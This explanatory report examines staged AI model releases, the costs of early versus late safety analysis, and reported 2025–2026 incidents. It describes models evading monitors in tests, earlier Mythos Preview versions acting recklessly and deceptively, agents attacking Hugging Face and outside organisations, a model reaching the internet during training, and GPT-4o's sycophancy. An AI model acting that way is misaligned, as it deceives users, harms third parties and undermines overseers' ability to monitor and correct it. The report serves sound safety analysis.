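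| How often the failure occurs | Chance of at least one in the trial | Expected number in the trial | Expected number after general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 sessions | Over 99.9% | 20 | 20,000 |
| Once in 10,000 | 86% | 2 | 2,000 |
| Once in 100,000 | 18% | 0.2 | 200 |
| Once in a million | 2% | 0.02 | 20 |

Staging works well for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. The developer will probably see it during the trial and can then pause access and repair the model, which spares later users about 2,000 failures. If the failure occurs once in a million sessions, the trial has a 98% chance of ending without a case. The failure then occurs about 20 times in general use.

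A clean trial therefore supports only a weak conclusion. After 20,000 sessions without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 6,700. At that rate, 20 million sessions would include about 3,000 failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure, the developer would need about three million sessions, or 150,000 people using the model 20 times each, which is too many people for a limited release.

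The formula also holds only if somebody notices the failure. If users and monitors recognise the one-in-10,000 failure only half the times it occurs, the chance of finding it falls from 86% to 63%. Noticing failures may become harder as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when asked to in tests. Astra also followed safety restrictions more reliably than Sol, so its failures may be rarer but harder to spot.

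### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues a piece of text, in February 2019. It published a small version immediately and larger ones over the following months, then released the full model's weights in November. As thezvi explains in *Claude Mythos*, the delay was a general precaution, because OpenAI didn't know how readily available machine-written text would affect the world. He considers the worry reasonable for its time, although GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

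The delay gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to study the smaller versions, and OpenAI concluded in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But that finding can't show whether staging prevented misuse or there was little to prevent. Early users had also tried weaker models than the one OpenAI eventually released, and OpenAI couldn't undo the final release.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In thezvi's view, a public release would have given attackers ways into every major operating system and browser.

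Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says the company introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of the model as an agent. Nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic recorded involved earlier internal versions. The company said the final version was greatly improved but not completely free of reckless and deceptive behaviour. Internal use may have contributed to this improvement, but further training might have produced it anyway.

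On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic opened the model to selected organisations under the name Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. They were to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Breakthrough* reports that Anthropic said at the time it didn't plan to release Mythos Preview generally. Anthropic intended to use the model to develop safeguards for similar models.

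Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after about six weeks, the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. These totals are self-reported, and some rely on the model's estimates of severity. In a separate scan of open-source software, people had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 flaws that the model rated as serious. They confirmed that 91% of those they checked were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

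The partners also found that although finding flaws had become easy, checking and repairing them still took people a long time. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 of them, and some maintainers asked it to slow down. Anthropic said the figure was low because most of the usual 90-day repair period remained, its count probably missed some patches, and the maintainers were overloaded. If it had released the model publicly in April, attackers could have used the model to search for the same flaws while the maintainers were still working through these reports.

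The partnership added about 150 organisations on 2 June. A week later, nine weeks after the restricted release, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). As with the later 5.2 versions, a small group of vetted customers received a less restricted version, Mythos 5 (AWS, 2026). Anthropic's system card describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as configurations of a new model, so the public never got Mythos Preview itself, and Anthropic could not assume that everything it had learned about Mythos Preview applied to the new model.

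*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. Anthropic took that last step only seven days later. The safeguards may have been almost finished, but outsiders can't tell from these statements whether Anthropic met its original standard or changed it. The US government later issued an export control directive to suspend all access to both models, so governments, as well as developers, can try to reverse a general release.

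### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's stages have often been shorter. In late June 2026 it gave GPT-5.6 to what it called a "small group of trusted partners" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*). It released the model publicly about two weeks later.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, had an even shorter first stage. On 3 September OpenAI released it to a limited set of organisations, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses were to use this early access to address vulnerabilities. But the rollout reached ChatGPT Plus, an ordinary paid plan, the next day, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. One day gave defenders very little time, since an open-source maintainer needs two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos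 Preview.

One day is also too short to find, fix and retest many problems in a model. The clearest change during the rollout was commercial. Sam Altman apologised for a "messy" launch, and OpenAI compensated paying customers for each day they waited. A spokesperson gave a shortage of computing capacity as one reason for the gradual release. A developer can therefore stage a release partly because it can't yet serve everyone, so a slow rollout doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is using the time to check safety.

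OpenAI's more important restriction was on what most users could do with Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that advanced cybersecurity work would be available first to a small group of testers, and then to members of Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defenders, but OpenAI gave no date for the second step. Everyone else got a version that refused more requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected the new safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work and planned to adjust them after launch.

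Customers can also introduce Astra in stages within their own organisations, because OpenAI lets administrators limit which websites and programs the model can use and then widen its access later. A cautious company can therefore run its own trial, even if OpenAI's lasted only a day.

On 5 November, nine weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model for finding and exploiting security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that selected customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for authorised attack testing, received it first, and that all approved Red customers would get access over several weeks. On the same day, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to every Red customer.

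GPT-6 Cyber came with stricter identity checks and more monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), and its training included a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI based these changes at least partly on failures during its own tests, so they are weak evidence that Astra's restricted customers had found anything.

### OpenAI's long-running model

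By July 2026, only OpenAI's own staff had been given the long-running model whose failures had led the company to pause access. While repairing it, OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to remember them. It also added a monitor that can pause a task and ask the user to review it, and the user can let the model continue after a false alarm. To test the repairs, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be of low severity.

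Limited access resumed several weeks before 20 July, and OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards by then. Its account gives no dates for the first use or the pause, so outsiders can't tell how long the repairs took. OpenAI also hadn't given a wider group access to the model, so the time from first to wider access can't be measured either.

Of the four cases, this one shows most directly how a limited release can find failures that tests miss. The evidence that the repairs worked is less convincing, because OpenAI tested the new safeguards on the failures that had prompted it to build them. Such tests are better evidence about those failures than about ones nobody has seen yet.

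### Harm during the first stage

A small first stage limits harms that grow with the number of users, but it does much less against a harm that needs only one user or one bad session. If a one-in-a-million failure would be catastrophic, the 2% in the table is the chance that the catastrophe happens during the trial, not the chance of a useful warning.

Developers can reply that severe failures often have milder, more frequent versions. Suppose for every catastrophic failure there are 100 near misses, such as attempts that a safeguard blocks. Near misses would then occur once in 10,000 sessions, and the trial would have an 86% chance of including at least one. A developer that investigates near misses can learn about a rare disaster without waiting for it to happen. This fails if no near misses come before the severe failure, or if staff dismiss a blocked attempt because it did no damage.

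Developers can also review a model before the first stage. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI now requires Astra-class models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. Staging can't replace these checks, because the first users are exposed to any problems the checks miss.

### Early users who differ from later ones

The detection formula assumed that the failure was equally likely for every user. Suppose instead that it affects only the one person in 1,000 who does an unusual kind of work, and occurs in a tenth of that person's sessions. The average is still one failure in 10,000 sessions, but a random trial of 1,000 people now has only a 58% chance of finding it, because the trial may include nobody who does that work. If the developer chooses testers only from other fields, the chance is zero however long the trial lasts.

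Selected testers can differ from the public in this way. Project Glasswing's partners are organisations with software to protect, and Anthropic requires new ones to meet its security standards. They can find out whether the model helps defenders, but they won't behave like criminals trying to get past its filters. Their work may also reveal little about how the model responds to a student or a small shop.

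A developer can widen access by adding groups unlike those that already have it. Anthropic's second group of partners included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, which were mostly missing from the first. Red teams can play the attackers that a restricted programme is meant to exclude. Neither measure covers everyone who will use the model, so the developer still needs monitoring and a way to restrict the model after general release.

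### How long a head start lasts

People can also get access to a restricted model without permission. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that a handful of outsiders reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, with help from a group member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Bloomberg said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies had access and thought a leak was bound to happen.

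The detection formula also applies to leaks, which become more likely as the group with access grows. If each person has a one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, and these chances are independent, a group of 50 has about a 5% chance of a leak and a group of 3,000 has about a 95% chance. A wider trial is therefore more likely to find failures, but also more likely to let attackers reach the model.

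An outsider may not need access to the original model to get similar abilities. OpenAI says some groups are trying to distil its models, which means training another model on the original's answers. Competitors can also develop similar abilities independently. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI released Astra three months later and claimed that it surpassed Anthropic's best models. If that claim is right, one competitor reached this level sooner than Anthropic expected many companies to.

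A temporary head start can still be worthwhile if defenders use it. Once maintainers have patched a flaw and users have installed the patch, attackers gain nothing from using the model to find that flaw. The benefit therefore depends on how quickly maintainers write patches and users install them. By late May, maintainers had patched only about 14% of the serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them, so much of this benefit was still to come. Anthropic had also confirmed 827 more flaws that it had not yet reported.

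### What defenders lose by waiting

Restrictions that keep attackers from using a model also exclude many defenders. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but Project Glasswing had about 200 partners after its June expansion. Lindner worries most about smaller companies, which may struggle to keep up with AI-assisted attacks and are unlikely to be early partners.

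Axios reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate security work. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin replied that the same abilities would make attackers more effective without adequate safeguards. Some security researchers still object, according to The Vanguard USA, that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This objection is strong if open-weight models are nearly as good as the restricted one. If they are much weaker, early public access would help attackers more than the current restrictions do.

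Developers can reduce the harm from waiting by choosing early users whose work protects many others. Anthropic estimates that for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When a partner fixes its software, small companies that use it also benefit if they install the update. Developers can also help people who don't have the restricted model. Customers used Claude Security, a product based on Anthropic's public models, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic notes that companies could patch these faster than open-source flaws because they were fixing their own code.

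OpenAI has used its restricted model on behalf of people who can't use it themselves. CNA reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet uses, and that OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says that maintainers have patched all the reported flaws, while CNA says only that OpenAI proposed patches for the critical ones. The difference matters because a proposed patch doesn't protect Linux users until maintainers accept it and users install it.

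## What do software and safety-critical engineering show about rework and speed?

When a fault appears during a staged release, the developer has to repair a model that people already use. An earlier analysis might have caught the fault when it took less work to fix, but the analysis would have taken time whether or not it found anything. Software engineers have argued about this trade-off since the 1970s, and they have many more finished projects to measure than AI developers do.

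### When does early analysis save time?

Suppose a team could analyse a new design before building it. The analysis costs c, and there is a probability p that it finds a flaw the team would otherwise have found late. Repairing the flaw costs E if the team finds it early and L if the team finds it late. Without the analysis, the team expects to spend p × L on the repair. With the analysis, it expects to spend c + p × E. The analysis therefore saves time when:

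p × (L − E) > c

Flaws that the analysis misses take the same amount of work in both cases, so they don't affect the result. The table shows invented examples, with all work measured in team-days.

| c | E | L | p | Expected saving on repairs | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 30 | 0.2 | 5 | Saves 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 30 | 0.1 | 2.5 | Loses 0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 30 | 0.1 | 2.5 | Saves 1.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 0.2 | 2 | Loses 1 |

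If the analysis takes three days and a late repair takes 30, the team breaks even at p = 0.12, or about one useful finding in every eight analyses. A team that finds flaws less often can still save time if it cuts the analysis to one day, but even one that finds them more often can lose time if late repairs take only 15 days.

### Do late repairs cost more?

People who favour early analysis usually assume that L is many times larger than E. The best-known source for this is Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Boehm used data from IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies to draw a curve in which the cost of fixing a defect in a large project rose about 100-fold before delivery. His curve for small projects was flatter.

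*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) looked for the evidence behind the belief that problems cost more to fix the longer they are left. Nearly every citation it found led back to Boehm's book or his related work. A NASA report, for example, listed nine sources for the rising cost of fixes, but only Boehm's book used real data from several projects. Most of the others were made-up examples or exercises.

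Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time by the minute. The table gives some of their median times for resolving a defect, which includes finding it, fixing it and checking the fix.

| Where the defect arose | Removed early | Removed late |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (unit test) |
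| Requirements | 13 minutes (requirements review) | 33 minutes (integration test) |
| Design | 11 minutes (design review) | 14 minutes (acceptance test) |
| Code | 10 minutes (code review) | 16 minutes (acceptance test) |

Late repairs usually took somewhat longer, but only the increase for planning defects was statistically significant. That increase was a factor of three, far below the increases on Boehm's curve.

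The study is good evidence against a universal 100-fold rule, but it doesn't show that late repairs always take little effort. The data stop before delivery, so they leave out emergency patches and damage to customers. A typical project had six or seven people and lasted about two months. All the teams used a process with frequent reviews, which may have kept defects from spreading. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed the process.

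The study is also observational. It did not randomly assign defects to be fixed early or late, so those that last until system testing may differ in kind from those that a colleague spots in a review. The break-even rule also needs averages, and a few very slow repairs can pull an average well above the median. Among requirements defects, the slowest tenth took at least 42 minutes to resolve at the requirements review and at least 126 minutes in system testing.

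Older figures on late fixes in large and safety-critical projects vary widely. Menzies and colleagues describe a workshop where engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that fixes after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones in large projects, but the engineers didn't provide the data. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, some non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

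In a million-line missile defence system, design changes took only about twice the effort of changes to the code and tests. Boehm credited a process that dealt with the riskiest parts of the architecture first. If he was right, early analysis helped keep the effort of late repairs low. A small difference in effort between early and late repairs is therefore weak evidence against early analysis, because the difference may be small only in projects that did the analysis.

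### How much does threat modelling find?

To estimate c and p for threat modelling, researchers have to watch people do it. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen did this with 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, ten teams used STRIDE to analyse a system for publishing digital newspapers. The teams had lectures on the method, four hours in a supervised lab and about ten days to finish at home. Two security experts then compared the teams' reports with a catalogue of threats that applied to the system.

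On average, a team spent 25 hours on the task, found 21 correct threats, reported five incorrect ones and missed 39. Teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour spent looking, or 0.9 per hour including the time spent writing them up. Precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, averaged 0.81. Recall, the share of applicable threats that a team found, averaged only 0.36.

The best team found 53 correct threats and the worst found eight. Teams that worked longer didn't find more. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system that had some security controls. They found 0.5 threats an hour, and their recall was 0.31. The students generally rated the method's difficulty as easy or normal, and they seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

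Low recall reduces p, because a flaw has to exist and the team has to notice it. Suppose a team catches 36% of serious flaws, the same share as for other threats. In the first example, where the analysis takes three days and a late repair takes 30, the analysis would then save time only if at least a third of designs contained a serious flaw.

Threat modelling also looks slow next to ordinary repairs. The students needed 33 minutes to find one correct threat, as long as the slowest median repair in the table above. At those rates, the method wouldn't save time even if every threat were a flaw that would otherwise have appeared in integration testing. This is a very rough estimate because it compares students with professionals, and about a quarter of the professionals' fixes were simple documentation changes. Still, it suggests that threat modelling saves time mainly by finding rare flaws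 that would take very long to repair later.

Professionals can target those flaws. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) observed industrial experts using two techniques, one that considers risk from the start and one that considers it only at the end. The experts who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. Overall productivity was about the same, so a count of threats per hour would not have shown the difference that matters most for L.

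Scandariato and colleagues also noticed a possible benefit in the third year. Before using STRIDE, all the teams neglected the requirements for authentication (checking who a user is), although their instructions told them to cover it. After using STRIDE, they specified hard-to-guess passwords, secure channels for sending them and session time limits. But the same students did both parts, so they may have improved partly because they knew the system better.

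Researchers have also run controlled experiments, but these mostly compare one method of threat modelling with another, as *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) does. In an earlier experiment with 63 students, those who used attack trees tended to list more threats than those who described how someone might misuse each function, though the researchers didn't check whether the threats were correct. To find out whether threat modelling saves time, researchers would need a comparison group that builds the same product without it.

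Field studies are similarly limited, because they can show why teams skip threat modelling but not how much rework it prevents. Karin Bernsmed and Martin Gilje Jaatun studied four Norwegian organisations in 2019 and wrote that threat modelling was hard for developers and not widely used in agile projects, where teams build software in short cycles. In *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues studied how organisations carry out threat modelling.

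### Microsoft's vulnerability counts

Microsoft made threat modelling part of its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security practices that became mandatory for its products in 2004. By the company's later count, Windows XP, released before the change, had 119 disclosed vulnerabilities in its first year, while Windows Vista, released after it, had 66, or 45% fewer. Over three years, the SQL Server 2000 database had 34 and SQL Server 2005 had three.

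These are large falls, but Microsoft had no comparison group that kept using the old process. Vista also had new built-in protections, and the number of disclosed vulnerabilities depends partly on how hard people look for them. The lifecycle combined threat modelling with training, code-checking tools and extra testing, so the totals can't show how much any one practice contributed. Scandariato and colleagues noted that Microsoft had never published figures on how well STRIDE itself worked.

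Even if the lifecycle caused the whole fall, the counts would provide little evidence about speed, because they reflect the patching Microsoft avoided but not the hours its engineers spent preventing vulnerabilities.

### Google's memory-safe code

Google has published figures on safety and speed for Android, its phone operating system. Much of Android is written in C and C++, languages in which a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't. Attackers often exploit these mistakes. Google has been writing more new code in Rust, a language designed to prevent most of them.

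According to The Hacker News (2025), memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that Google's own Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than its C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in code review. After accepting medium and large changes, engineers rolled back the Rust ones about a quarter as often as the C++ ones.

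Rollbacks are a fairly direct measure of rework. Vander Stoep explains that a rollback can require a software rebuild, delay other teams and lead to an investigation, which may add safeguards to the process.

This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after count, because both languages were in use at the same time. Google matched changes by size and counted only those made by its own Android developers, many of whom write in both languages. But it didn't assign work to the languages at random. If teams tended to choose Rust for newer, self-contained parts of Android, those changes might have been easier to review and less likely to fail in any language. Google was also evaluating its own programme, and its comparison leaves out the cost of training people and building tools.

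The estimate for vulnerabilities is less certain. Just before release, Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in the company's older C and C++ code. Two or three more discoveries would triple or quadruple the Rust rate, and people have had much longer to find mistakes in the older code.

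Rust guards against one class of flaw, so these figures don't measure threat modelling. But they show how a security measure might save more time than it takes, if a team does most of the work once and every later change benefits. If a move to a safer language took 300 team-days and then saved a tenth of a day on each change, the team would recover that time after 3,000 changes. Experts can't spread the work of an analysis over many releases if they must repeat it for each one.

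### Approval boards and small releases

A gate can make c much larger than the hours reviewers spend, because finished work may wait days for them to meet. *Streamlining change approval* discusses this problem. It comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now run by Google Cloud that surveys people who build and run software. In DORA's 2019 results, organisations that required approval from a senior manager or an outside board delivered software more slowly, and DORA found no evidence that fewer of their changes failed.

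Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA attributes this to slow approval, which leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches that are more likely to cause problems. It recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automatic tests to catch mistakes early.

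These are correlations from a survey, and the causation could run the other way. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after their systems become unstable, so those with unreliable software may be more likely to have a board even if the board does no harm. DORA is probably right that slow approval leads to larger batches, but a survey can't establish how much of the poor performance this explains.

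*Implementing technology change*, a report by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, draws on records of more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. About 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major ones. Approval boards passed more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year.

The FCA thinks the boards' high approval rate raises questions about how much assurance they provide. But a high approval rate can also mean that teams fix problems before the meeting because they expect a review. To distinguish between these explanations, the regulator would need to compare similar changes with and without a board. The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents, so its results don't support getting rid of oversight altogether.

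Firms that made smaller and more frequent releases had better results, but part of the difference could come from how incidents are counted. If a firm splits one change with a 4% chance of causing an incident into ten changes with a 0.4% chance each, the expected number of incidents stays the same, while incidents per change fall by 90%. The FCA also considered how severe the incidents were and how long they lasted, so counting may not explain the whole result. Small releases also give engineers fewer changes to search through when something breaks.

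DORA has since studied teams that write software with AI tools. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in the amount of software delivered and a 7.2% fall in delivery stability. In its 2025 report, greater use of AI was associated with more software delivered, but still with less stability. These findings are also survey correlations, but they suggest that writing code faster may move the delay to testing and repair. This matters to AI developers because their engineers now use AI to write much of their code.

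### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. The company regularly sends Falcon small files of detection rules to respond to new threats without changing the main program. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a new kind of rule introduced in February. The definition for this kind of rule listed 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. Testers didn't notice because their test rules accepted any value for the 21st piece, so Falcon never looked for it. The first few rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers also accepted any value, so they worked. The July file contained a rule that needed a specific value for the 21st piece. When Falcon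 tried to read the missing value, it went past the end of the list and Windows crashed.

An automatic check approved the file because it, too, expected 21 values. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* adds that the company hadn't put these files through the same tests and reviews as updates to the program itself. A developer can create this sort of gap by deciding how carefully to review a change based on its label rather than its possible effects.

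In this case, early repair would have taken much less work than late repair. On the day of the failure, CrowdStrike wrote a check that compares the two numbers, and it was in use eight days later. But customers had to recover their computers, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of Falcon installations to be back online. If an engineer had asked in February what would happen when a rule requested information that Falcon didn't supply, the answer could have saved a great deal of work.

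But other companies can't estimate p from this case. People study CrowdStrike's update because it failed, and most updates don't fail. A fair calculation would also include the time spent analysing all the harmless updates.

The evidence for gradual rollout is more direct. According to CrowdStrike's *PIR Executive Summary* (2024), the file affected machines that were online during the 78 minutes between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC. Those machines crashed the next time Windows sent Falcon a certain kind of notification, so even a small first group would probably have revealed the fault quickly. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, it might have stopped after about 85,000 failures instead of 8.5 million.

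Investigators know exactly how the fault caused the crash, so this conclusion doesn't depend on comparing companies. CrowdStrike now sends each new set of rules to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each step, and lets customers choose when to receive them. The waiting leaves customers in the last group without protection against new attacks for longer than everyone else.

A company could also use a gradual rollout as an experiment by choosing the first machines at random and comparing their crash rate with the rate on machines that hadn't received the update. Few of the other practices discussed here are as easy to test, because a company can't easily develop the same product twice.

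### Fast cycles in certified software

Engineers who build aircraft, medical devices and industrial control systems have to show a regulator or an independent assessor that their software is safe. This requirement doesn't rule out short development cycles. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, doesn't prescribe a particular order of work. An American medical-device association published guidance on agile methods in 2012, and the US regulator later recognised it.

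Norwegian researchers developed one such approach, called SafeScrum, for software that must meet a general safety standard for industrial equipment. The team writes and tests the software in cycles of a few weeks, but handles the hazard analysis and overall safety requirements outside those cycles. When a requirement changes, engineers work out which parts of the design and safety evidence the change affects. They can then redo only the affected work, much as a developer might redo individual claims in a safety case.

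The evidence that these methods are faster comes mainly from companies' accounts of their own projects. Menzies and colleagues' data include 19 aviation projects and 15 medical-device projects, and most teams in the study worked in short increments. However, the researchers couldn't test these groups separately because the samples were too small and the repair times varied too much. So teams can clearly combine certification with short cycles, but there is much less evidence about how much time they save.

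SafeScrum also depends on a fairly stable list of hazards. A team can rewrite a pump's control software every few weeks while the ways the pump can hurt someone stay the same. If new hazards appeared in every cycle, the team would have to do hazard analysis within each cycle.

### Applying this to frontier models

AI developers write a lot of ordinary software, including the systems that isolate models, control access and monitor agents. The evidence applies almost directly to this software. A mismatch between two parts of a monitoring system could go unnoticed for months, as CrowdStrike's did, until a model does something that triggers it. Changes to a model's instructions, tools or filters carry the same risk. A developer that reviews new weights thoroughly but treats a new tool as a minor update would repeat CrowdStrike's mistake.

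The evidence is harder to apply to the models themselves. Menzies and colleagues counted any change needed to make finished work correct as a defect, which assumes that developers know what "correct" means. CrowdStrike could write a program to check whether its software supplied 20 inputs where 21 were expected. But a frontier model has no complete specification, so testers may disagree about whether a response is a defect.

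The missing specification also makes it harder to measure how well threat modelling works. The security experts had a catalogue of threats to compare the students' reports with, so they could work out that the students had missed 64% of them. No such catalogue exists for a new model, so a developer can count the threats its analysts found but can't calculate what share of all the threats these are. It may become overconfident, as the students did.

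The effects of a repair are also harder to predict in an AI model than in ordinary software. When CrowdStrike added its missing check, engineers could predict fairly well what the new code would do. Retraining a model to remove one behaviour may change others, so the developer has to repeat many of its tests, which makes L larger. If a three-day analysis could prevent a retraining that would take 100 team-days, and the early repair took five, the developer would break even at p = 0.03, or one useful finding in about 32 analyses.

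Often, though, the developer can add a filter or restrict a tool instead of retraining. If that takes eight team-days, the same analysis would have to find a flaw every time to break even. The quick repair leaves the dangerous ability in the model, which may be acceptable for a minor fault but not for a serious one. The developer has to decide which kind of repair it would accept before applying the break-even rule.

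Early repair may also be impossible. If no analysis could have predicted a failure, as may have been true of OpenAI's long-running model, p is zero for that failure, however much work the repair takes. The developer can still save time by preparing tests and safeguards that are likely to be useful whatever the model does, such as a reliable way to stop it.

The break-even rule also leaves out the main reason for analysing catastrophic risks. To include it, let q be the amount by which the analysis lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and let H be the harm the catastrophe would do, measured in the same units as the other costs. The analysis is then worthwhile when:

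p × (L − E) + q × H > c

In the example where p is 0.1, the team loses half a day. If the analysis also lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in 10,000, and the catastrophe would be as bad as losing 100,000 team-days, the extra term is worth ten team-days and the analysis is well worth doing. But the developer's delivery records would almost certainly show only the half-day loss.

Most of H would also fall on people outside the company. A developer that counts only its own repairs and delays will therefore stop analysing sooner than those people would want, even if it measures every other term correctly.

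## What have late-found risks and safety delays cost AI developers?

To use the break-even rule, a developer must know how often its analysis finds a serious problem and how much work a late repair would take. No AI developer has published those figures. But since April 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have withdrawn an update, paused training several times and held back models they had planned to release, and have publicly explained most of these decisions. Their explanations give a rough idea of how much work and delay result from finding a problem late, although outsiders have checked very little of what the companies wrote.

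### Nine cases from 2025 and 2026

Companies don't publish their full threat models, so the fourth column of the table is a judgement based on what each developer had said it tracked or tested.

| Case | Problem | Stage | Did existing analysis cover it? | Delay | Work redone or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Excessive flattery | General availability | Partly: no release test measured it | Rollback began after three days | Return to the old version, new tests |
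| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | No particular fault announced | Just before release | Yes | About three weeks | More safety tests |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A way around its safeguards | General availability | Yes, but people disagreed about how serious it was | About 18 days without access | Not public |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attacked another company | Evaluation | Partly: monitoring didn't cover all research | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | Isolation, network controls, monitoring |
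| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Hacking ability at the Critical level | Development | Yes | Several weeks, overlapping with the previous row | Moving research to more secure systems |
| Anthropic's evaluations, July 2026 | Claude attacked outside organisations | Evaluation | Partly | Several weeks for some training | Review of old tests, automatic blocking |
| OpenAI training run, September 2026 | A model reached the internet | Training | Yes, but staff had missed a faulty setting | 11 days | Attack tests, software patches |
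| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Risk of unauthorised actions | Tests before release | Yes | Release cancelled | Not public |
| Anthropic's November 2026 measures | Misuse filters below the required standard | Before release and before pretraining | Yes | At least six weeks for pretraining, no end date for releases | Better filters, more security work |

Adding up the delays would be misleading because some overlap, and because a week without training is a different loss from a week in which customers can't use a product. Companies rarely announce release dates in advance, so outsiders usually have only the developer's word that a model came out late.

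### GPT-4o and the open-weight model

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version flattered people and praised poor ideas, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later and finished about a day after that.

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI said that its usual tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the model anyway. OpenAI had researchers working on sycophancy, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured it.

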